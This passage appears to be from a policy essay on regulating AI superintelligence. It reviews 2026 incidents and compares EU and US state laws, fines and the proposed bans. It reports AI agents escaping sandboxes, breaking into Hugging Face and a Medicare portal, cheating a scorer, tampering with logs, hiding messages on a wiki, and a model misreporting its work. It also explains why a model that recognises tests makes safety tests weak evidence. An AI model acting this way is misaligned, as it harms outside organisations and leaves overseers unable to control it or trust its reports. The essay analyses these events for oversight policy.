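(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05

or 5%, which is a useful result. But if dangerous models usually recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, the chance after a pass is

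(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19

or about 19%, so she has learned almost nothing. The test and the score are the same in both cases. A more capable model is better at spotting the clues that distinguish a test from real use, so the same pass is weaker evidence of its safety.

A failed test of behaviour usually deserves more weight than a passed one, because a model that is hiding something has little reason to misbehave during a test. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In its own tests, OpenAI found that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI shelved the release in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports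 in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

This is the process that a testing law is meant to produce, though no law required it. If a revised version passes, the results will be harder to interpret, because OpenAI will have to work out whether the model has become more honest or better at recognising the tests.

Failing a safety test can also be a misleading guide to how a model behaves in real use. The UK AI Security Institute found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than older OpenAI models to attack targets outside its assignment by tampering with software those targets relied on. The Next Web reported that it did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute stressed that these were simulations. A model that recognises a simulation might break rules there that it would follow elsewhere.

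A different problem with capability tests is that models can become too capable for them to measure. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR put GPT-4, released in 2023, at three and a half minutes. By May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours.

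METR can find the point where a model fails half the time only if it has plenty of tasks that the model fails, so the measurement is least reliable for the most capable models. To extend the scale to a month, METR would have to devise many month-long tasks and find skilled people to do them for comparison. If a law imposed duties on the most capable models, for example those with a time horizon above forty hours, a regulator using METR's present tasks could not tell which models the law covered.

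### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

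| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Another alarm followed the failure of a service that the agents shared | Staff found that someone had taken administrator control, and shut the service down |
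| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a further alarm | Staff began to investigate |
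| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved, told Hugging Face and began containment |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model involved |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI, whose models were behind it, did. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack from end to end, but that it did not know whose system it was. It had also gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer.

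OpenAI had received its own warnings much earlier. The June alarm came two weeks before the break-in and led staff to the right test. They also saw that the agents were using an internal service to leave messages for one another. The people in charge of incident response did not see why those messages mattered, even after the July alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, which seems fair. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

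So the monitoring worked better than the staff's interpretation of its alarms. That is a reason for hope, because a company can change its procedures faster than it can invent a new way of detecting misbehaviour. But the staff understandably let the activity run, since they had reason to expect strange behaviour from a test of hacking skill. Engineers who see hundreds of harmless anomalies a week will probably misjudge some dangerous ones.

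For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for a total of six days. They studied about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages between 7 and 13 July. According to the report, the agents developed a way to cheat on the test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

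OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's answers, while METR thinks they mostly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. On either account, they broke into another company to get a better score, not to escape from OpenAI. Their attempts to alter the logs still matter for regulation, because an inspector who read only the score and the official record could have misjudged both the models' skill and their behaviour.

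Duties that begin when a company releases a model would not have helped, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

A duty to report incidents might have helped, but only with a very short deadline. OpenAI found the compromise on 5 July, so a fifteen-day deadline would have let it wait until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A 24-hour deadline would have given a regulator about five days' notice. But the report would have described a security problem inside one company, and an official probably would not have noticed what OpenAI's own responders had missed.

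A duty to stop the tests would have had a better chance of working. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after discovering that someone had taken control of part of its research network. If the law had required it to keep the tests off until senior staff could explain what the agents had been doing, the break-in of 11 July would probably not have happened. A review might not have found the weakness the agents used to get out, because nobody knew about it, but the agents could not have used it while they were switched off.

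### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. A government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent got around the refusal and read files that were not public. An OpenAI spokesperson said the files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

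Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days after the breach, while reviewing old training and test records because of the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It told no one in Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, when it emailed an address that the government agency Services Australia keeps for tips from the public about security flaws.

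The government then caused a further delay. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, according to documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

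OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said his colleagues had written to technical staff because they had treated the breach as a technical matter. He said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Questioned by the inquiry, he agreed that Australia might never have found the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

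A reporting duty would have made a clear difference here, but it would not have removed the whole 84-day delay. A rule that gave OpenAI 72 hours from discovery to report the breach would have brought the news by 14 August, 27 days sooner but still 57 days after the breach. Naming a government office to receive such reports could also have saved most of the nine days that Canberra lost. Only monitoring at the time of the test could have shortened the 54 days between the breach and its discovery. OpenAI now has such monitoring, and Kwon told the hearing that it had let the company warn the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

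A reporting duty works only if the company knows about the incident and admits it. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, which OpenAI's agents had been using as a message board. Moderators had started deleting the pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the posts stopped abruptly after visits to the site from sources connected with OpenAI. The researchers inferred that staff had found out and shut the agents down.

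OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of its records and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. Outsiders cannot check either company's search, so comparing companies by the number of incidents they report may reward the ones that look least carefully.

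Independent investigators would help if the company does not decide what they see. OpenAI limited the outside review of the Hugging Face attack to about a week of activity, and the review did not cover the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued for giving investigators far more access, including the ability to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. Companies are unlikely to grant all of this voluntarily after an embarrassing failure, which is a good argument for requiring it by law.

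### Pauses that nobody ordered

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was slowing down. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources into safety work. The company later explained in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

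In another escape a few weeks later, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be training offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause in which OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found ways out of the sandbox and onto the internet, and that OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses.

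The public learned only on 23 October that training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they found in a separate pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

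OpenAI paused twice in two months and gave up a product launch, which undermines the common claim that competition makes it impossible for an AI company to stop. But the pauses were short, and an 11-day pause is a poor guide to what a company would do if safety required six months and its rivals carried on. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop, what counted as a repair and when to start again. A regulator with the power to approve the restart would have had to judge whether the repairs were good enough, and METR and Redwood's experience suggests that this takes more access than outsiders usually get.

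### Two readings of the same summer

On one reading, people are already losing the ability to oversee systems that are nowhere near superintelligent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that, with current methods, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. The September escape supports this reading because it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its defences.

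These incidents can also be read as a dangerous industry learning to be safer. Flying became safe partly because airlines and manufacturers changed their procedures and aircraft after investigators studied accidents and near misses. No one is known to have died in these incidents. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the June breach, but its monitoring flagged the September one in 15 minutes. The company also found that its agents were far less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software its customers use. In some cases the rate fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI could always switch the agents off once it understood what they were doing, so none of these incidents was a full loss of control.

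The hopeful reading fits the record so far slightly better. Detection has improved greatly, and the agents were not very good at hiding. OpenAI reports that when the agents tried to deceive the scorer, they stated this explicitly in their written reasoning. But none of these agents could have resisted a shutdown, so nothing that happened in 2026 tests Yudkowsky's worry that a system may behave differently once it can win.

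No one has observed a superintelligence, so all this evidence about overseeing one is indirect, but some of it should still apply. An on-call engineer who dismisses an alarm, a company that waits thirty days to report, and an agency that doesn't read the warning would be just as harmful with a much more capable system, and a law can change all three. The agents of 2026 were open in their written reasoning and unable to resist a shutdown, but no law can guarantee that their successors will be the same. A delay of two and a half hours was short enough to stop an agent that had reached a chatbot, but it might be far too long for a system that was copying itself to other computers.

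## What AI laws in force require for each risk

Laws on frontier AI already existed when OpenAI made its pauses in 2026, though no regulator ordered them. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage the models' risks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. Each of these laws covers both biological weapons and loss of control. They make each developer write down its own limits and keep to them, and mostly leave open how safe a model must be.

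### One definition for both risks

SB 53 concerns *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same definition.

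This definition covers both an accident that seriously injures 51 people and the extinction of humanity. None of the three states has a higher category for existential risk with stricter duties or larger penalties.

The states exclude from catastrophic risk any information that anyone could find in substantially similar form without an AI model. The legal test therefore includes uplift, the help a model gives beyond what is already available, so a chatbot that only repeats a textbook adds no catastrophic risk. The exclusion probably doesn't cover a chatbot's explanation of why one person's experiment failed, because no textbook contains that answer.

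The EU's equivalent is *systemic risk*, which has no minimum number of deaths. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, must always assess four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code is voluntary, as its chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but the duties it helps developers meet are compulsory.

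| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Code requires an assessment of every covered model | Framework must address expert-level help with a weapon | As California | As California |
| Loss of control | Code requires an assessment of every covered model | Framework must address evasion of control, including during internal use | As California | As California |
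| Scale of harm | No fixed number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | As California | As California |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Revenue needed for the fullest duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Two or five days for some kinds | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
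| Outside check | Commission can evaluate models | None required | None required | Annual independent audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

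The EU's compute threshold, which the online guide *EU AI Act* summarises, is a tenth of the American one. All three states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which partly addresses the worry that developers now improve their models after initial training. A developer could still stay under the limit by training a small model to imitate a large one. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

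Most biological design tools probably fall outside these laws, because the laws apply only to general-purpose models. A specialised model that reads and writes genomes could still help someone make a weapon. If an attacker used both a chatbot and a specialised tool, the laws would cover the chatbot's developer but usually not the tool's.

### Promises that developers write for themselves

In all three states, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased models from theft, and managing the risks of using a model internally, such as the model getting around its oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The laws therefore apply before a product goes on sale, when a loss of control might begin.

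Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results, but it does not need anyone's permission to release the model. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

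The EU's coverage of internal use is less clear. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association, says the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack might have qualified for this exclusion, since OpenAI never intended to release it. However, under European Commission guidance, the Act covers some internal uses, such as processes essential to a service the company sells. Once the Act applies, the developer must assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*.

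A state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so the developer's voluntary promises are enforceable as long as they stay in the document. But the developer can change the framework at any time without official approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The rule also encourages vague promises, because it is harder to show that a developer failed to take appropriate measures than that it failed to run a particular test. New York's legislators may have seen this problem, since their law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and California's does not.

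A company can easily withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic had pledged in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the new version dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

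A serious argument for dropping a pledge to pause is that the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one overtakes it. But the pledge matters most in a close race, because a company with a large lead has little to lose by stopping. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, since a developer can delete a pause from its legal framework by publishing the new text and explaining why. A law that required a pause would also bind competitors within the government's reach, which would remove much of the reason for abandoning the pause.

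### Incidents that developers may not have to report

The three states define a *critical safety incident* narrowly. Theft of model parameters or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once the catastrophe has happened. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is the only kind of incident that doesn't require harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

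The 72-hour reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois probably would not have led to earlier disclosure of OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare site, even if they had been in force. The breach probably would not have qualified for reporting, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around a government website's refusal rather than OpenAI's own monitoring.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, because some of the agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI could have argued that the tampering happened during a test of hacking and didn't make a catastrophe more likely. A regulator might have disagreed, but only after finding out what had happened, and the developer first decides whether to report.

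The European Code has a category that seems to fit the attack better. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The American states could copy this, or require reports of any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. They would receive more reports of trivial incidents, but would also learn of failures while they were still small.

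New York and Illinois improve on California's deadline for reporting an incident, which is 15 days after the developer discovers it. They give developers 72 hours, which can start as soon as developers know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

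### Why it is easier to write a standard for DNA orders

All four laws refer developers to good practice without defining it. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards, but names none. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for developers to adopt "at least the state of the art" in many cases. Under the commitments listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must keep systemic risks "acceptable", and each developer proposes what counts as acceptable. A developer that uses the best available method of controlling an AI system can still be unsafe if that method is inadequate.

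A rule on DNA orders can be much more precise. NSTM-6, the American screening policy, can rely on verified software because the software can be tested with an order for a known dangerous sequence.

Nobody can yet write an equivalent rule for controlling an AI system, because researchers have no agreed test that stays informative when the model detects that it is being tested. Tests for dangerous DNA sequences don't have this problem, because a sequence is the same whoever orders it.

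But the four AI laws have no outside standard for biology either. Each developer decides what counts as expert-level assistance, and the dispute over Anthropic's CB-2 threshold showed how much that decision depends on the threshold's wording. Researchers can test a model's virology skills better than its obedience, yet no law sets a score above which a developer must withhold the model. The contrast is therefore mainly between the rules for DNA orders and the rules for AI models. The lack of an outside standard for models matters more for superintelligence, because a biological attacker who gets past a model's safeguards may still have to buy materials.

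Standards could also cover some parts of control. An inspector could hire people to attack a sandbox, measure how long the developer's staff take to notice, and check that they can switch the agents off. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes a proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September 2026, that would ask NIST to develop ways to discover and control AI agents. Such standards would probably have helped against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They would be less reliable against a superintelligence, which might find a weakness the hired attackers missed.

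### Audits and the power to withdraw a model

From January 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the public and the state receive a redacted version of the report.

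The auditor mainly judges whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This assessment could have been useful at OpenAI, where alarms reached the staff but nobody with enough authority stopped the tests.

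The European Commission has stronger powers. According to its own web pages, it can demand documents (*Article 91*) and have its AI Office or independent experts evaluate a model (*Article 92*). It can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (*Article 93*). None of the state laws gives an official a comparable power. A recall could stop biological misuse of a model that is not open-weight. It might also work for a system that was becoming hard to control, if the Commission acted while the developer could still turn the system off.

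### What a violation could cost

Suppose that a developer with a yearly worldwide turnover of $50 billion breaks these laws. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a maximum fine of 3% of turnover for a developer this large, so the most it could pay is

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

The American maximums are far smaller, as the time the developer needs to take in the money shows.

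| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| California, any violation; New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |

If the developer committed ten violations in each state, it could owe $66 million in state fines, made up of $10 million in California and $28 million in each of the other two. That is less than twelve hours of its revenue.

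Now suppose that skipping a safety assessment would let the developer release its model two months before a rival and earn an extra $5 billion in profit. In Becker's inequality, *g* is $5 billion and *p* × *s* is at most $1.5 billion, a figure reached only if the Commission is certain to catch the offence and imposes the largest fine. The state fines barely affect the calculation, so a company that cared only about money would skip the assessment.

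If skipping some tests would only save the developer $20 million, the European fine would deter it as long as the chance of paying the maximum was above one in 75. A state fine of $3 million would not deter it even if the developer was certain to pay. So the EU's fines are large enough to make a company do its tests but not to make it give up a valuable lead, and the state fines alone are too small to do either.

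Companies care about more than fines. If the Commission had the model withdrawn and EU customers supplied a fifth of the developer's revenue, the developer could lose up to $10 billion a year. A court case would also alarm investors and employees. Some companies may intend to obey the law anyway, as Hart thought most people in a working legal system do. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which is a good sign, though the bill was easy for them to support because it largely requires what they already do.

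### Punishing conduct before anyone is hurt

A fine for causing human extinction could not deter anyone, because no court or government would be left to enforce it, and no victims would be left to sue. In Becker's terms, the probability of punishment is zero for the outcome that legislators most want to prevent. AI executives would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but an executive who thinks the risk is small, or expects a rival to take it anyway, may still go ahead.

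Law can avoid this problem by punishing conduct that comes before the harm. Police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone, and a state can prosecute someone for making a biological weapon without waiting for its release. The AI laws already allow fines before anyone is hurt. A state can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or failing to report an incident. The Commission can fine one that withholds documents or refuses access to a model.

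The lack of survivors therefore rules out relying on liability, but not regulation in general. Drunk-driving laws work partly because researchers know how alcohol affects drivers and the police have a breath test. The AI laws mostly punish developers for failing to assess, disclose or keep a promise, and a developer could do all three and still build a system it could not control. To punish the dangerous step itself, legislators would have to define it, using either a test of controllability, which does not exist yet, or a cruder limit on compute or capability.

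### Enforcement so far

Officials have had little time to use these laws. The Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and by December SB 53 had been in force for less than a year. New York and Illinois cannot punish violations of their laws before 2027, and Illinois' first audits are more than a year away.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the laws are working, even with more time. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary, but with the information anonymised and combined. Readers could not use that summary to compare what OpenAI told California with what it later told the public.

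The state has no routine inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 partly support this criticism, because Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and outside researchers described the agents' message board on the German wiki. The attorney general could have read about both only after they happened.

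Whistleblowers could give earlier warning. California protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel inside the company. Illinois requires such a channel too, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an advance by that state. New York's law has no whistleblower protections. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and large developers will pay for it. A dedicated staff may notice more problems than an attorney general who waits for complaints.

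### What the federal government could add

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws already form a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states. Congress could still replace them. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California and New York can also accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole law only if it required audits at least as strict as the state's.

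Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. The bill would go further than any of the state laws. According to WLRN, it would create a senior Commerce Department post for AI security, whose holder could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

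A power to suspend development addresses the main weakness of the fines, which is that a developer can treat them as a cost of doing business. But an official who had to show that a catastrophe was "imminent" might not use the power in time. Even OpenAI's own staff did not foresee the Hugging Face break-in after the alarm of 5 July, so such an official would probably have let the tests continue. A lower standard, such as an unexplained loss of control over any internal system, would lead to more unnecessary suspensions but make it more likely that a necessary one happened in time.

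The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down, which could include cutting off users. This would help with biological misuse of a model on the company's own servers and with an AI agent that had begun to misbehave. It would do little if a system had already copied itself elsewhere, or if staff did not realize they needed to use the switch, as happened at OpenAI in July.

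Neither bill had become law by mid-September. The House was about to break until after the midterm elections, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI legislation could not be rushed. President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court.

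The accord covers much of what Illinois' audit rule covers and could start sooner. But it shares a weakness with Anthropic's old pledge to pause, which is that a company can stop complying when that becomes expensive. The state laws might help a little. If a developer falsely claimed to follow the accord, that might count as a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and a state could fine it, though not for abandoning the accord openly.

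### Whether modest rules lead to stronger ones

People who want superintelligence banned disagree about whether these laws help. Some think a modest law can lead to a strict one. Incident reports and protected whistleblowers make alarming behaviour public, which might persuade politicians to act. Regulators learn which companies can build the most dangerous systems, which they would need to know to enforce a ban. Politicians who have voted for one AI law may also find it easier to vote for another.

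Weak rules could make stronger ones less likely if politicians decide that the existing rules are enough. Time campaigners spend on a weak bill is also time they can't spend on a stronger one. Sometimes this loss is close to zero, because an organisation can endorse a bill in an afternoon and there may be no stronger bill to work on.

Psychologists have studied something similar in individuals. In experiments on the *foot-in-the-door effect*, researchers ask people for a small favour and then test whether they are more likely to agree to a larger one. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, and the small request sometimes made people less likely to agree. Even a strong effect would tell us little about legislatures, whose members answer to voters and lobbyists and change at elections. Strong rules have followed some weak ones, while other weak rules have stayed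 weak. When a strict law follows a weak one, growing public concern may have caused both.

The American AI laws are a small test of the two views. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel". SB 53 did not displace SB 1047, because SB 1047 had already failed.

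Illinois then took California's text and added compulsory audits. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, both in May (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The legislators voted before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain why this law was stronger. Having a tested text to copy probably made it easier to add the audits. The Frontier Act is weaker evidence for the hopeful view because its sponsors introduced it just after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack.

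Some of the same history supports the pessimists. At the signing ceremony, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards rather than bans. A legislator who likewise sees safeguards as an alternative to a ban may feel that passing them is enough. A federal law modelled on SB 53 could do more damage to stricter rules if it also pre-empted state laws, because Illinois would then lose its audits.

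So far, modest rules seem to have led to slightly stricter ones, at least in the states. But the first compulsory audits will begin in January 2028, more than two years after SB 53 was signed in September 2025, and they will still mainly check whether each developer kept its own promises. That pace might be good enough for biological misuse, where each improvement can prevent some attacks, but it would be too slow for superintelligence if a developer built one before the stricter laws took effect.

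## Proposed bans on superintelligence and the record of earlier prohibitions

People who expect a superintelligence to be uncontrollable see little value in laws that mostly hold developers to their own promises. They want to make building a superintelligence illegal. A ban would spare officials from judging which superintelligence is safe, but someone would still have to recognise a banned system early enough to stop its developer, and developers in other countries would have to stop as well.

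### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

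The bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would permanently ban AI systems that exceed human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute one (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). The ban would also cover weaker systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

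This bill, though written against superintelligence, would also outlaw models with the biological skills that worry biosecurity experts, a blunter restriction than any law in force. California's SB 53, for example, lets a developer release such a model as long as the developer follows its own framework.

Alongside the ban, the bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold the EU uses. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already public. Taken literally, this would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw.

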